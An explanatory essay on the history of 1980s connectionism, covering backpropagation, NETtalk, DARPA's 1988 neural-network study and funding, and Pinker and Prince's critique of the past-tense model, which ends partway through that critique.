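# Why the 1980s neural-network revival stalled, and what its critics said about connectionism as a model of the mind

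## Connectionism and the revival of 1982 to 1988

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple connected units, and the connection strengths they learn, best explain mental processes. The same networks are also machines that learn from examples, so the idea has one history in psychology and philosophy and another in engineering.

In the 1980s psychologists, physicists and computer scientists took up neural networks again after more than a decade of neglect. Enthusiasm peaked between 1987 and the early 1990s. By 2000 most machine learning researchers had moved on to other methods, and some linguists, psychologists and philosophers had argued that such networks could not explain language, rules or reasoning. Neural networks have since come back on a scale that few people in 1988 expected. Their return makes it possible to ask which of the old problems came from the limited computing power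 of the time and which are inherent in neural networks.

### The classical view

When the revival began, most people in AI and in the study of the mind held the classical view, also called symbolic AI, that thinking consists of applying rules to structured symbols, as a program or a logic does. One example in engineering was Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes how such systems were built. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, wrote down what they heard as rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they followed the chain of rules back to the bad one and asked the expert how to fix it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince, both defenders of the classical view, described the matching theory of the mind in their 1988 critique,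 *On Language and Connectionism*. They called it the "central dogma" of modern cognitive science that intelligence comes from processing symbolic expressions. The theory was attractive partly because of the analogy with computers. A programmer can understand a program completely without knowing anything about chips, so perhaps a psychologist could understand the mind's program without studying neurons.

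### Units, weights and patterns

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and contains no rules that anyone could look up. Each unit multiplies the value of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection (a positive weight excites, a negative one inhibits), adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the total. In the simplest networks, that number is 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Most networks of the 1980s instead used the sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), a smooth S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 for very negative totals to 1 for very positive ones. Some units receive the input, others give the output, and a hidden layer is a set of units in between. The network learns by changing its weights.

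A unit in a connectionist network may stand for one thing, such as a particular word. The more interesting possibility is a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units codes each item and each unit helps code many items. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, gives a small example that can be checked by hand. Four units represent the sight of an object and four represent its smell. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). Each weight is a quarter of the product of the two activations it joins. The first smell unit therefore has incoming weights of −¼, +¼, +¼ and −¼, and the sight of the rose gives it a total of −1, which is correct. The other three also come out right. If one sight unit stops working, every smell unit still gets the correct sign at three quarters of the strength.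 The same sixteen weights can also store the sight and smell of a steak, with no weight belonging to either item alone, if the steak's weights are added to the rose's and the two sight patterns are uncorrelated.

The restriction to uncorrelated patterns comes from this very simple way of setting weights, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. Better learning rules remove the restriction. Connectionists in fact wanted patterns to overlap. A chapter written with Geoffrey Hinton in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) uses the example of apes and onions. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it a bit more likely that gorillas do. In a network with distributed representations this happens automatically, because the patterns for the two animals share active units, so changing the weights leading out of one pattern also changes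 the effects of the other. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections fall on the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes tied only to whatever is peculiar to chimpanzees. A scheme with one unit per animal needs an additional mechanism to do the same. The chapter also acknowledges a drawback, which is that overlap between unrelated items causes interference.

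### The perceptron and its disappearance

None of this was wholly new in the 1980s. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, with money from the US military, built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognizing images. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes a machine with a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts the weights whenever the machine gives a wrong answer, and it is guaranteed to find weights that solve the problem if such weights exist.

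In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems on what machines with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute. The usual example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 if neither or both are. The input patterns that require the same answer are the ones least alike, and no choice of weights from two inputs straight to one output can compute it. Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit (threshold 0.5) with a weight of −2. If the other weights are all 1, the output unit comes on for either input alone, and the hidden unit turns it off when both are on.

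Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units helped, but nobody had a rule for finding their weights, because training examples specify only the desired output, not what the hidden units should compute. They wrote of their "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers was sterile, though they considered settling the matter an important research problem.

Hardly anyone in AI tried to settle the question. Rosenblatt had died by the mid-1970s, and the main textbooks of the period largely left out neural networks. Patrick Winston's, the most widely adopted, never mentioned them, although Winston specialized in learning and vision. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in 1983, writing of earlier attempts to start from a random network that "none of them have met with any degree of success." Engineering schools continued to work on learning machines under the name of pattern recognition, and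 according to Communications of the ACM, the revival also grew up largely outside the leading AI centers.

### Hopfield networks and the Boltzmann machine

The physicist John Hopfield supplied the first piece in 1982. In a Hopfield network every unit connects to every other, the weight from unit i to unit j is the same as the weight back, and each unit is either on or off. Hopfield assigned to every state of the network a quantity that physicists would recognize as an energy,

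E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

where s_i is the state of unit i and w_ij the weight between two units. Let the units update one at a time, each coming on if its total input is positive and going off if it is negative. No such step can raise E, so the network must run downhill until it reaches a state from which no single change leads lower. If one sets the weights so that the patterns to be remembered lie at the bottoms of the valleys, the network becomes a memory. Start it on a damaged or partial pattern and it slides to the nearest stored one. The capacity was modest (100 units could hold about 15 random patterns before recall became unreliable), but physicists now had a reason to care, since they had been studying magnetic materials with the same mathematics for years.

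Hopfield's network had no hidden units, so it did not address the limits of perceptrons that Minsky and Papert had described in 1969. The Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1985, addressed them by including hidden units. It keeps Hopfield's symmetric weights and energy function but makes the units random. A unit comes on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is the drop in energy from switching it on and T is a parameter called the temperature. At a high temperature the units flip almost freely. As the temperature falls, the network settles into low-energy states and gets trapped less easily in the first local minimum it reaches.

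A Boltzmann machine learns in two phases. In the first, the input and output units are fixed to a training example while the hidden units settle. In the second, the whole network runs freely. The learning procedure measures how often each pair of connected units is on together in each phase, then changes the weight between them in proportion to the first frequency minus the second. The free-running phase serves as a control, because the activity reaching a hidden unit in the first phase can reflect both the examples and the network's other weights. Subtracting the second frequency removes the part that the network generates on its own.

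The Boltzmann machine could learn, but slowly. Hinton and Sejnowski, in their chapter for Rumelhart and McClelland, tested it on two rows of eight units, where the second row was a copy of the first shifted one place left, one place right or not at all. The network had to name the shift. No single unit gave any clue to the answer, so the network had to find useful combinations of units, and most of its 24 hidden units did become sensible detectors of them. But training took 9,000 sweeps with 40 settlings in each, or 360,000 settlings in all, which Hinton and Sejnowski called excessively slow even for low-level perceptual learning. After training, the network named the shift correctly between 50 and 89 percent of the time, depending on how many units in the first row were on. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

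### The PDP group and backpropagation

The chapter appeared in 1986 in a two-volume work that became the standard text of the revival. Hinton and two psychologists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, had decided in December 1981 to write a book on network models, which they expected to take six months. They gathered a discussion group at the University of California, San Diego, and chose the name parallel distributed processing, or PDP, for the kind of model they had in mind.

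*Parallel Distributed Processing* began its case against the classical view with ordinary acts. To pick up a small knob to the left of a coffee cup, a person has to take account of the knob, the cup, the desk and the joints of the arm all at once. A reader can identify three smudged letters, none legible alone, because only one combination makes a word. A program that checks such constraints one after another takes longer with each added constraint, whereas people get faster when they have more to go on. The brain's parts are also slow and noisy. A neuron needs several thousandths of a second to respond, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, and much of the work must happen in parallel. Rogers and McClelland, looking back more than 25 years later, still describe the volumes as an answer to the shortcomings of the symbol-processing approach.

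The chapter on learning, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, had the most lasting influence. It described backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an output error and changes each weight to reduce that error. The three also published the method in *Nature* in October 1986, and that paper spread it to other sciences. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each arrived at a similar method by 1985.

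The smallest network that shows how it works is a chain: one input unit x, one hidden unit h and one output unit y, with weight w₁ from input to hidden and w₂ from hidden to output. Let x = 1, let both weights be 0.5, and let the target t be 1. The forward pass gives

h = σ(w₁x) = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622

y = σ(w₂h) = σ(0.311) ≈ 0.577

The error is half the squared miss, E = ½(t − y)² ≈ 0.089. To reduce it one needs to know how E changes when each weight changes a little, and the chain rule of calculus gives this as a product of simple factors. The slope of the sigmoid at an output y is y(1 − y). For the later weight,

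∂E/∂w₂ = −(t − y) · y(1 − y) · h ≈ −0.423 × 0.244 × 0.622 ≈ −0.064

The first two factors together, (t − y) · y(1 − y) ≈ 0.103, are the output unit's error signal. The hidden unit has no target of its own, and this is where Rosenblatt's rule had nothing to offer. But the hidden unit affects the error only through w₂, so its share is the output's error signal times w₂, times the hidden unit's own slope:

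∂E/∂w₁ = −0.103 × w₂ × h(1 − h) × x ≈ −0.103 × 0.5 × 0.235 × 1 ≈ −0.012

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error. With a learning rate of 0.5 each weight moves by half its gradient in the opposite direction, to about 0.506 and 0.532, and the output rises from 0.577 to 0.582. Then one repeats the procedure, usually many hundreds of times. (The earlier weight got less than a fifth of the correction that the later one got, a harmless thing in a network this shallow and a serious one in a deep one.)

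In a larger network, a hidden unit multiplies the error signal of each unit it feeds by the connecting weight and adds up the results. The rest of the calculation is the same. Because the method reuses these error signals, one backward pass yields the gradient for every weight and takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Testing each weight by nudging it would take a separate forward pass for each. Researchers switched from threshold units to sigmoid units because the product above is useless with a threshold unit, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite.

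Back-propagation lacks Rosenblatt's guarantee of finding a solution whenever one exists. With hidden units, the error can have local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces it even though a better set of weights exists elsewhere. A procedure that only ever reduces the error may get stuck in one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replied that they had trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and only two runs had got stuck. One successful run took 558 passes through the four cases. Some solutions surprised them. To judge whether a string of six digits is symmetric, the network needed only two hidden units. Each unit's weights were equal in size and opposite in sign on either side of the middle, in the ratio 1:2:4, so that only a mirror image cancels exactly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, say this ability to create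 useful new features distinguishes back-propagation from the perceptron's rule.

The PDP chapter concluded that it had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism of 1969 was misplaced. It was plainly right that a useful learning rule for hidden units existed, but the evidence for anything larger was thin. The problems were tiny, and in most of them the network saw every possible case during training, so the results did not show whether it would do well on new ones. The chapter acknowledged these limits and said that the procedure had not yet been tried on many very complex problems.

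### NETtalk

A year later, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a network that turned written English into speech sounds. This was the demonstration that caught the public's attention, and it did involve new cases. English spelling is a good test because it is both regular and irregular. For example, "brave" and "gave" share a vowel that "have" does not. Commercial systems such as DECtalk handled this with hand-written rules and a table of exceptions that took up about a million bits.

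NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and was trained to output the sound of the middle one. Each letter position had 29 input units, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units that coded stress and features of the sound, such as whether it is voiced and where in the mouth it forms. The network had 18,629 adjustable weights, including thresholds. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained it by backpropagation on two texts, a transcript of a first-grade child talking informally and a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words.

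| Training | Test | Sounds correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child's speech, 1,024 words, 50 passes | The same words | 95% |
| Child's speech, 1,024 words | The next 439 words from the same child | 78% |
| 1,000 common words, no hidden units | The same words | 82% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The same words | 98% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The whole dictionary, no further training | 77% |
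| The same network after five passes through the dictionary | The whole dictionary | 90% |

They played the output through DECtalk's voice, bypassing its pronunciation rules, so listeners could hear the network learn. At first it used one sound for all vowels and another for all consonants, producing babble. Then it learned the boundaries between words, and after ten passes through the training data its speech was intelligible. The American television show *Today* featured it.

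The results support much of the excitement about NETtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that its weights held about 80,000 bits and the dictionary nearly two million, so the network could not have been looking up pronunciations in a stored list. Random changes to the weights did little damage unless they were large. The patterns in the hidden units fell into two clear groups, vowels and consonants. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with quite different weights but nearly the same grouping.

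These percentages, however, are for single sounds. At 78 percent per sound, a word of five sounds would come out entirely right less than a third of the time, if the errors were independent. A network without hidden units, of the kind Rosenblatt could have trained, already got 82 percent of the common words' sounds right. Adding the hidden layer raised this to 98 percent, a large gain but much smaller than a television viewer would have supposed. The model was weaker still as psychology, and its makers said that it was too simple to be a good account of how people learn to read. Unlike NETtalk, children can already talk and know whole words before they learn to read.

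### Three things a connectionist might mean

Even if a network matches what people do, it is unclear what follows for the classical view. Pinker and Prince, though opponents of connectionism, drew a fair distinction on this point, and the later arguments depend on it.

On the first reading, called implementational connectionism, networks are the machinery that carries out symbolic rules. One network might match an input against memory and another might pair a rule's input with its output, while the wiring between the networks follows the structure of the rules. Classical theories would remain mostly intact but would need some revision, since some steps that theorists assumed were laborious may be easy for networks, and some they assumed were easy may be laborious.

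Eliminative connectionism goes much further, holding that networks will replace rules in the explanation of thought and that nothing in the finished network will correspond to the parts of a symbolic theory. A rule such as "add -ed to form the past tense" would then roughly summarize what speakers do but play no part in causing it. Pinker and Prince point out how far this departs from the comparison of the mind to a computer, where the program and a description of the circuits are both exact, at different levels.

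They place "revisionist-symbol-processing" connectionism between the two. In this view, the mind contains symbols, in the sense of separate items that have meanings and enter into logical relations, but the nature of the network requires symbols and operations that nobody would have proposed from studying language or reasoning alone.

The PDP authors held different positions, and the same author could take different positions in different chapters. The chapter on distributed representations recommends treating them as a way of implementing the symbolic schemes of AI, with some unexpected properties, rather than as an alternative to those schemes. This is close to the first position. McClelland and colleagues compare their models to subatomic physics, which describes the inside of the atom without denying that atoms interact, but they add that the larger units of classical theory will often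 prove to be poor approximations. Rumelhart and McClelland's chapter on English verbs argued that a child learning the past tense need not work out any rules, which Pinker and Prince reasonably took as eliminative.

The effect of a criticism depends on which of these it targets. If people's use of language turns out to require rules, that would undermine the eliminative position but not the implementational one. The implementational position may become less interesting, though, since a psychologist who accepts it can go on writing rules and leave the networks to neuroscience. A failure of training is a different problem. A network that cannot learn a task, or loses it again on learning the next, is no use as a working model to anyone, whatever they believe about symbols, but a better learning procedure might fix that. It was the eliminative claim that made connectionism sound revolutionary,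 and Pinker and Prince reported a widespread feeling that it would succeed or fail depending on whether it could account for human language.

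## The DARPA study of 1988 and the money that followed

In the summer of 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began to consider funding neural-network research on a large scale. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran cites an estimate that DARPA had supplied about three quarters of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, so its opinion mattered. Jasper Lupo, a manager at the agency, called for position papers and received almost 300. DARPA also commissioned a national study, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran from October 8, 1987 to February 26, 1988. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had worked on learning machines since 1959, directed the study. Its panels heard some 250 presentations, including one by Minsky.

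The final report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), begins with signs of enthusiasm. A neural network meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 had drawn 60 people. In 1987, about 2,000 attended a conference in San Diego in June (Olazaran puts it at 1,500), and about 750 attended another in Denver in November. Olazaran also reports a count by two MIT management researchers, who found that the field grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Most of these people were new to the field. At a meeting in Utah in 1986, Widrow heard a speaker credit a result to "Widrow" in 1963, and nobody in the room knew that he was there.

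In his overview, Widrow wrote that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over solid work, and that they came easily to a field whose members talked of modeling the brain or building computers from brain-like parts. His remedy was to show that networks could solve important, difficult problems "in a unique and superior way." The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the panels shortly before his death, asked for much the same in three questions that the panelists kept repeating: What good are neural networks? How do you know? What other techniques would do the same job, and how well do they work?

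Many of the panelists were themselves leading proponents of neural networks. Their cautious findings therefore deserve more trust than their hopeful ones.

### What the panels found

The theory was clearest about what a network can represent. One layer of units splits the possible inputs along a straight boundary, two layers can mark out a convex region, and three can mark out a region of any shape. The mathematics of whether a network can learn the right region covered only networks of modest size, and nobody knew how training time would grow on large, real problems. The panels warned that if training time grew fast and training needed human supervision, it might take as much effort as conventional programming. They expected neural networks to find a niche beside existing methods rather than replace them.

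Of the 77 neural-network applications that researchers described for the study, only four were in use. Nestor, a company in Rhode Island, had a system that judged loan applicants. GTE was installing a network to monitor a light-bulb production line, and Intel had built a recognizer for a vocabulary of 100 words. The fourth, and the greatest commercial success, was a device that stabilized voice signals on nearly all long-distance telephone systems. This device consisted of a single unit and the light-bulb monitor had a single layer, so neither used hidden units, the advance that had set off the revival.

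Feynman's third question was hard to answer well for the networks that did use backpropagation. One of Sejnowski's learned from 104 sonar echoes to tell a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor. It classified another 104 echoes with 90 percent accuracy, about as well as human operators and conventional classifiers. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory trained a network to recognize ten vowels spoken by 67 people, and after 50,000 trials its error rate equaled that of the best conventional method. The famous NETtalk did worse than DECtalk, the commercial system whose voice it used. NETtalk's admirers pointed out that it had taken a summer to develop and DECtalk about 15 years. Klatt, whose work lay behind DECtalk, replied that the comparable part, the rules for turning letters into sounds, had taken three years. Matching conventional systems was a good result for a young method that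 needed so little hand-crafting, but it fell short of the superiority Widrow had asked for.

### The hardware of 1988

The panels measured computers by how many connections they could store and how many they could process per second. Processing a connection means multiplying a value by a weight and adding the result to a total.

| Machine | Connections stored | Connections per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
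| IBM PC/AT | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| VAX minicomputer | 32 million | 100,000 |
| Connection Machine (65,536 processors) | 64 million | 13 million |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| MX-1/16 (experimental, projected) | 50 million | 120 million |

NETtalk, with its 18,629 weights, would fit on the personal computer and run once in under a second, but vision required much larger networks. One group was using a VAX to run a network of 17 million connections that filled in the outline of a tank half hidden by trees in a laser-radar image. At 100,000 connections a second, a single pass takes 170 seconds. Keeping up with 30 images a second would require 510 million connections a second, about 5,000 times the speed of the VAX and four times what the designers of the MX-1/16 hoped for. The panels estimated that a typical simulator processed 10 million connections a second and a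 fly a billion. In speech, they thought that a system with human-like abilities would have to match sounds against 50,000 words in real time, 500 times the vocabulary of Intel's product.

Yet the applications of the day did not strain the available machines. Most ran on cheap personal computers because their developers had no money for anything better, and presumably people picked problems that would fit. The panels concluded that hardware was holding back the important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness." They projected that within five or six years, special analog, optical and other chips could reach about a trillion connections a second. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, which reprints an article of February 1989, describes DARPA's target as the complexity of a bee's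 nervous system. "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," said Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research.

The panels were right that the machines were far too slow, but the remedy came from ordinary digital chips, which improved so quickly that they overtook the specialized ones, as Alspector and Dietterich (2020) recount in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*. Their article puts a graphics processor of about 2020 at 10 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or some 5 trillion connections, which is nearly ten thousand times what the tank network would have needed. The panels' general conclusions did not mention a shortage of training examples, which an engineer at the defense contractor SAIC later named as one reason the networks of the period had disappointed.

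### From $390 million to $33 million

The study led to a proposal for an eight-year program costing $390 million. The press rounded this up; Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, wrote of more than $400 million. According to a trade-press report that Olazaran quotes, Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. Lupo told the 1988 San Diego conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb." The proposal came to about $49 million a year, roughly what DARPA had been spending annually on all of AI. Its AI spending over the previous ten years had totaled some $500 million.

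The agency approved less than half the recommended annual funding. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported on November 8 that DARPA would spend $33 million over 17 months and then decide whether to continue. Olazaran gives the same sum but says 28 months, and Alspector and Dietterich say two years. The program therefore got between $14 million and $23 million a year, depending on the period used.

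Fields called even this a gamble. He said small networks had achieved modest results on small problems, and the belief was that large networks would achieve much more on large problems. The theory was "not good enough to support that statement," so DARPA would have to find out by experiment. The belief has turned out to be right, though with more data and computation than any $33 million program could have obtained in 1989.

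DARPA designed the program largely around Feynman's third question. One of its three goals was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI, signal processing and control theory on tasks such as recognizing military targets and continuous speech. The other two were better theory and better hardware. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* adds sonar to the tasks and says much of the money would go to comparing the speed, accuracy and cost of networks with those of Bayesian classifiers, which are statistical programs that pick the most probable category.

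Alspector and Dietterich say that networks showed "clear superiority" in speech, target recognition and sonar, and that these successes turned the trial into a full program lasting eight years in all. They give no scores and do not say which rival methods the networks beat. Alspector had sat on the study's hardware panel and designed neural network chips in those years, so this is a participant's account. It does establish that DARPA was satisfied enough to keep funding the work. The claim of superiority is harder to reconcile with the same article's statement that statistical methods, which had better theoretical foundations, dominated machine learning from the 1990s until the 2010s.

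Eight years from 1988 would take the program to about 1996, so federal funding continued after many academic researchers had lost enthusiasm. In Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008), the Air Force physicist Leonid Perlovsky recalled of the 1990s, "You would say 'neural networks,' and you would get funding." The Army supported an eight-year effort to diagnose faults in tank engines from 30 sensors, then canceled it in 2002 after three generations of working models. By 2008 DARPA had no neural network projects, and Perlovsky, who still worked on neural networks, avoided the term when asking for money. Some observers thought the agency had spent too much and expected results too soon. DARPA returned to neural networks in 2009 with a deep learning program.

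### The expert-systems collapse

Symbolic AI was in trouble at the same time. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a rule-based program like Mycin. Roland and Shiman (2002) describe in *Strategic Computing* how DARPA set out in 1983 to get a general-purpose version that users in any field could fill with their own rules. The plan called for 30,000 rules, firing at 12,000 a second. DARPA gave initial contracts of $1.8 million to Teknowledge and $1.3 million to IntelliCorp. Both were young California companies that the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had helped to found. Neither produced the general tool. Teknowledge's system came late and could not combine all the abilities the company had promised. At IntelliCorp each researcher worked on one part of the problem, and the parts did not connect. Both companies survived by building custom systems for individual clients.

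The market was meanwhile failing. Many expert systems ran on costly computers designed for LISP, the programming language that AI researchers favored. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash to competition from cheaper desktop machines. Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's main computing office in the fall of 1987, as Widrow's panels were starting work for a different office. Schwartz believed that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for narrow tasks and that AI had found no general principles. On his first trip to the West Coast, he had the contractors stand one by one in a hotel dining hall and justify their funding in 15 minutes or less. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp learned that their support would end by 1990.

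This collapse both helped and hurt neural networks. Lupo's foreword lists the "serious re-examination" of AI among the reasons for holding the study, so the failure of one approach made room for the other. But according to a trade-press report quoted by Olazaran, DARPA was also cautious about the $390 million because it had already put half a billion dollars into AI.

Two parts of DARPA's AI program, speech recognition and natural language understanding, did better than planned. The speech recognizers used statistical models of sounds and word order, which researchers fitted to recorded examples. A neural network would have had to outperform these models as well as hand-written rules.

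### A controversy closed and reopened

Olazaran explains differently why money and people come and go. The thesis starts from the principle, taken from the sociology of science, that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a dispute. A dispute closes when one side has gathered so many allies, resources and arguments that the other can no longer make its case plausible. The winning view then looks technically superior, but on this account its superiority results from the closure and cannot explain it. Olazaran holds that the argument over perceptrons closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the 1980s. In a paper for *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran adds that Minsky and Papert's proofs were usually read as showing that researchers had to abandon the approach, and that this reading owed much to the rise of symbolic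 AI as an institution with money and authority to distribute.

Much of the DARPA episode fits Olazaran's account. Minsky and Papert's theorems had not changed, yet the report called the field's long disrepute undeserved. The organizers recruited prestigious allies, including the Nobel laureates Leon Cooper and David Hubel. The recommendation went well beyond the evidence, which consisted of four products in use and several comparisons in which neural networks matched older methods. Olazaran insists that the field's growth followed from the reopening of the controversy and did not cause it. DARPA's money, at least, was not the cause of the growth, since the largest numbers of newcomers had arrived in 1986 and 1987, before the agency announced its program.

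Later events fit this account less well. Olazaran predicted in 1991 that this time the controversy would not end with the rejection of either side. Within a few years, according to IEEE Spectrum, neither symbolic AI nor neural networks was in academic fashion, and the methods that replaced them had hardly figured in the dispute. An account built around two opposing camps has trouble explaining a third that wins by doing better on shared tests. Olazaran could reply that someone has to decide which tests count, and that DARPA's own favorable evaluations did not keep the money coming. That is a fair answer about funding, but it does not explain the hardware limits, because winning more allies could not have made a VAX process 510 million connections a second.

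## The past-tense model and Pinker and Prince's critique

While DARPA was funding comparisons between neural networks and sonar classifiers, linguists and psychologists were arguing over a network that produced past-tense forms, such as "walked" from "walk". The model appeared in the second PDP volume in 1986, and the eliminative claim about language rested on it more than on any other model.

### Why "goed" looked like a rule

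English-speaking children go through three overlapping stages with the past tense. At first they use only a few past forms, mostly of very common verbs, and usually get them right. Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* gives a typical list: "came", "got", "gave", "looked", "needed", "took" and "went". Only two of the seven are regular. Later they know many more verbs, most of them regular, and begin to say "comed" and "goed" instead of "came" and "went". Finally the irregular forms return and coexist with the regular ending. These changes are gradual. In the middle stage a child may use "went", "goed" and "wented" in a single conversation, and the mistakes take several years to disappear.

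Children say "goed" even though adults do not, so they cannot be copying it. They also add "-ed" to words they have never heard. In a 1958 experiment, Jean Berko told children that a man in a picture was "ricking" and asked what he did yesterday, and many of them answered "ricked". The usual conclusion was that children work out a rule, "add -ed", and apply it too widely until they have learned the exceptions.

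Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network with no rule stored anywhere would go through the same stages. They compared language to a honeycomb. A geometrical rule describes its regular cells, but the cells form because balls of wax press against one another, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

### The model

The network had 460 input units for the sound of the verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. It had no hidden layer. Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 weights.

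The sounds in a word come in a certain order, but a set of units that are on or off has no order. The model therefore represented each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. With # for the edge of a word and A for its vowel, "came" becomes #kA, kAm and Am#, which can be put back together in only one way. One unit for each possible triple would have required over 42,000 input units, as many output units, and about two billion connections, so each unit stood for a triple of sound features instead. One unit, for example, came on for any word that had a vowel between two stop or nasal consonants (such as k or m). A single triple of sounds turned on 16 of these units. The model also deliberately turned on most of the units that differed from those 16 in one neighboring sound, which was meant to help it apply what it learned from one verb to similar ones.

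Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units and turned on with a probability that rose with the total, as in the Boltzmann machine. The model learned by Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, every weight from an active input unit increased by 1 and the output unit's threshold decreased by 1. If it was on when it should have been off, these changes were reversed. The model didn't need backpropagation because it had no hidden units, so every unit being trained had a known target.

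A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why such a network would start producing "goed". Each input pattern turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps the last, so (2, 5, 8) gives (2, 5, 7). The one exception, (1, 4, 7), stays unchanged. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on that exception and one regular pair, 20 times each. It learned both about equally well, because two examples do not establish a pattern. Then they trained it on all 18 possible inputs. Now 17 of every 18 examples required swapping the last unit, and after ten rounds the network was swapping the last unit of the exception too. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. But the weights change only when there is an error, so once the network made few errors on the regular patterns, most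 corrections came from the exception. These corrections accumulated on the connections from units 1 and 4, and after 500 rounds the network nearly always got the exception right.

The past-tense model used 506 verbs, sorted by frequency. It was trained first on the ten most common, eight of them irregular, for 10 cycles. Another 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, were then added, and the model was trained on all 420 for another 190 cycles. The 86 rarest verbs were kept out of training to test the model.

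For the first ten cycles, the network did as well on irregular verbs as on regular ones. From the eleventh to about the thirtieth, forms like "gived" were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. Then the correct forms became stronger again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

The network also reproduced some details of children's speech that it wasn't designed to reproduce. Preschoolers often leave a verb unchanged if it already ends in t or d, and so did the network. Children say forms like "blowed" more readily than forms like "catched", and the classes of irregular verbs fell in roughly the same order for the network. The explanation was that "caught" ends in a t, as many regular past forms do, whereas "blew" doesn't fit the general pattern at all. Given irregular verbs it hadn't seen, the network produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung"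 for "cling", alongside "weeped" and "clinged".

Rumelhart and McClelland's model handled regular and irregular verbs, both familiar and new, with a single procedure. They concluded that the child "need not figure out what the rules are", or even discover that there are any.

### A code that loses words

Pinker and Prince argued over more than a hundred pages that the model was wrong, but they also called it a tour de force. They admired it for being explicit enough to be proved wrong, which they thought almost unheard of in research on child language.

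Pinker and Prince first criticized how the model encodes sounds. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Cut into triples, *albal* becomes #al, alb, lba, bal and al#. *Albalbal* contains the same five triples, three of them twice, but the network cannot tell the words apart because a unit that is already on cannot come on again. The code also hides similarities. "Slit" and "silt" have no triple of sounds in common, though sounds often change places like this as languages develop ("bird" was once "brid"). Using features of sounds instead of whole sounds helps only a little.

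The network could also learn some patterns too easily. Suppose that a language formed its past tense by reversing the verb, so that "pit" became "tip" and "brag" became "garb". No known language does this, but the network could learn it as easily as it could learn to leave the verb unchanged. Copying a word requires a strong weight from each input unit ABC to the matching output unit ABC, and reversing it requires one from ABC to CBA. All weights start at zero, so neither pattern has an advantage. A theory of how children learn language should explain why they never encounter some patterns, but this network could have learned any of them.

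### Words that sound the same

Because its only input was sound, the model had to give verbs that sound alike the same past tense. But English verbs that sound alike can have different past tenses. The past tense of "ring" is "rang", while the past tense of "wring" is "wrung". "Lie" becomes "lied" when it means to tell an untruth and "lay" when it means to recline.

Verbs made from nouns take the regular past tense even when they sound like irregular verbs. A general "ringed" a city with artillery, not "rang" it, and a baseball player whose fly ball is caught "flied out," not "flew out." Pinker and Prince explain that only verb roots can be irregular, and a verb that comes from a noun has no verb root, even if the noun itself came from an irregular verb.

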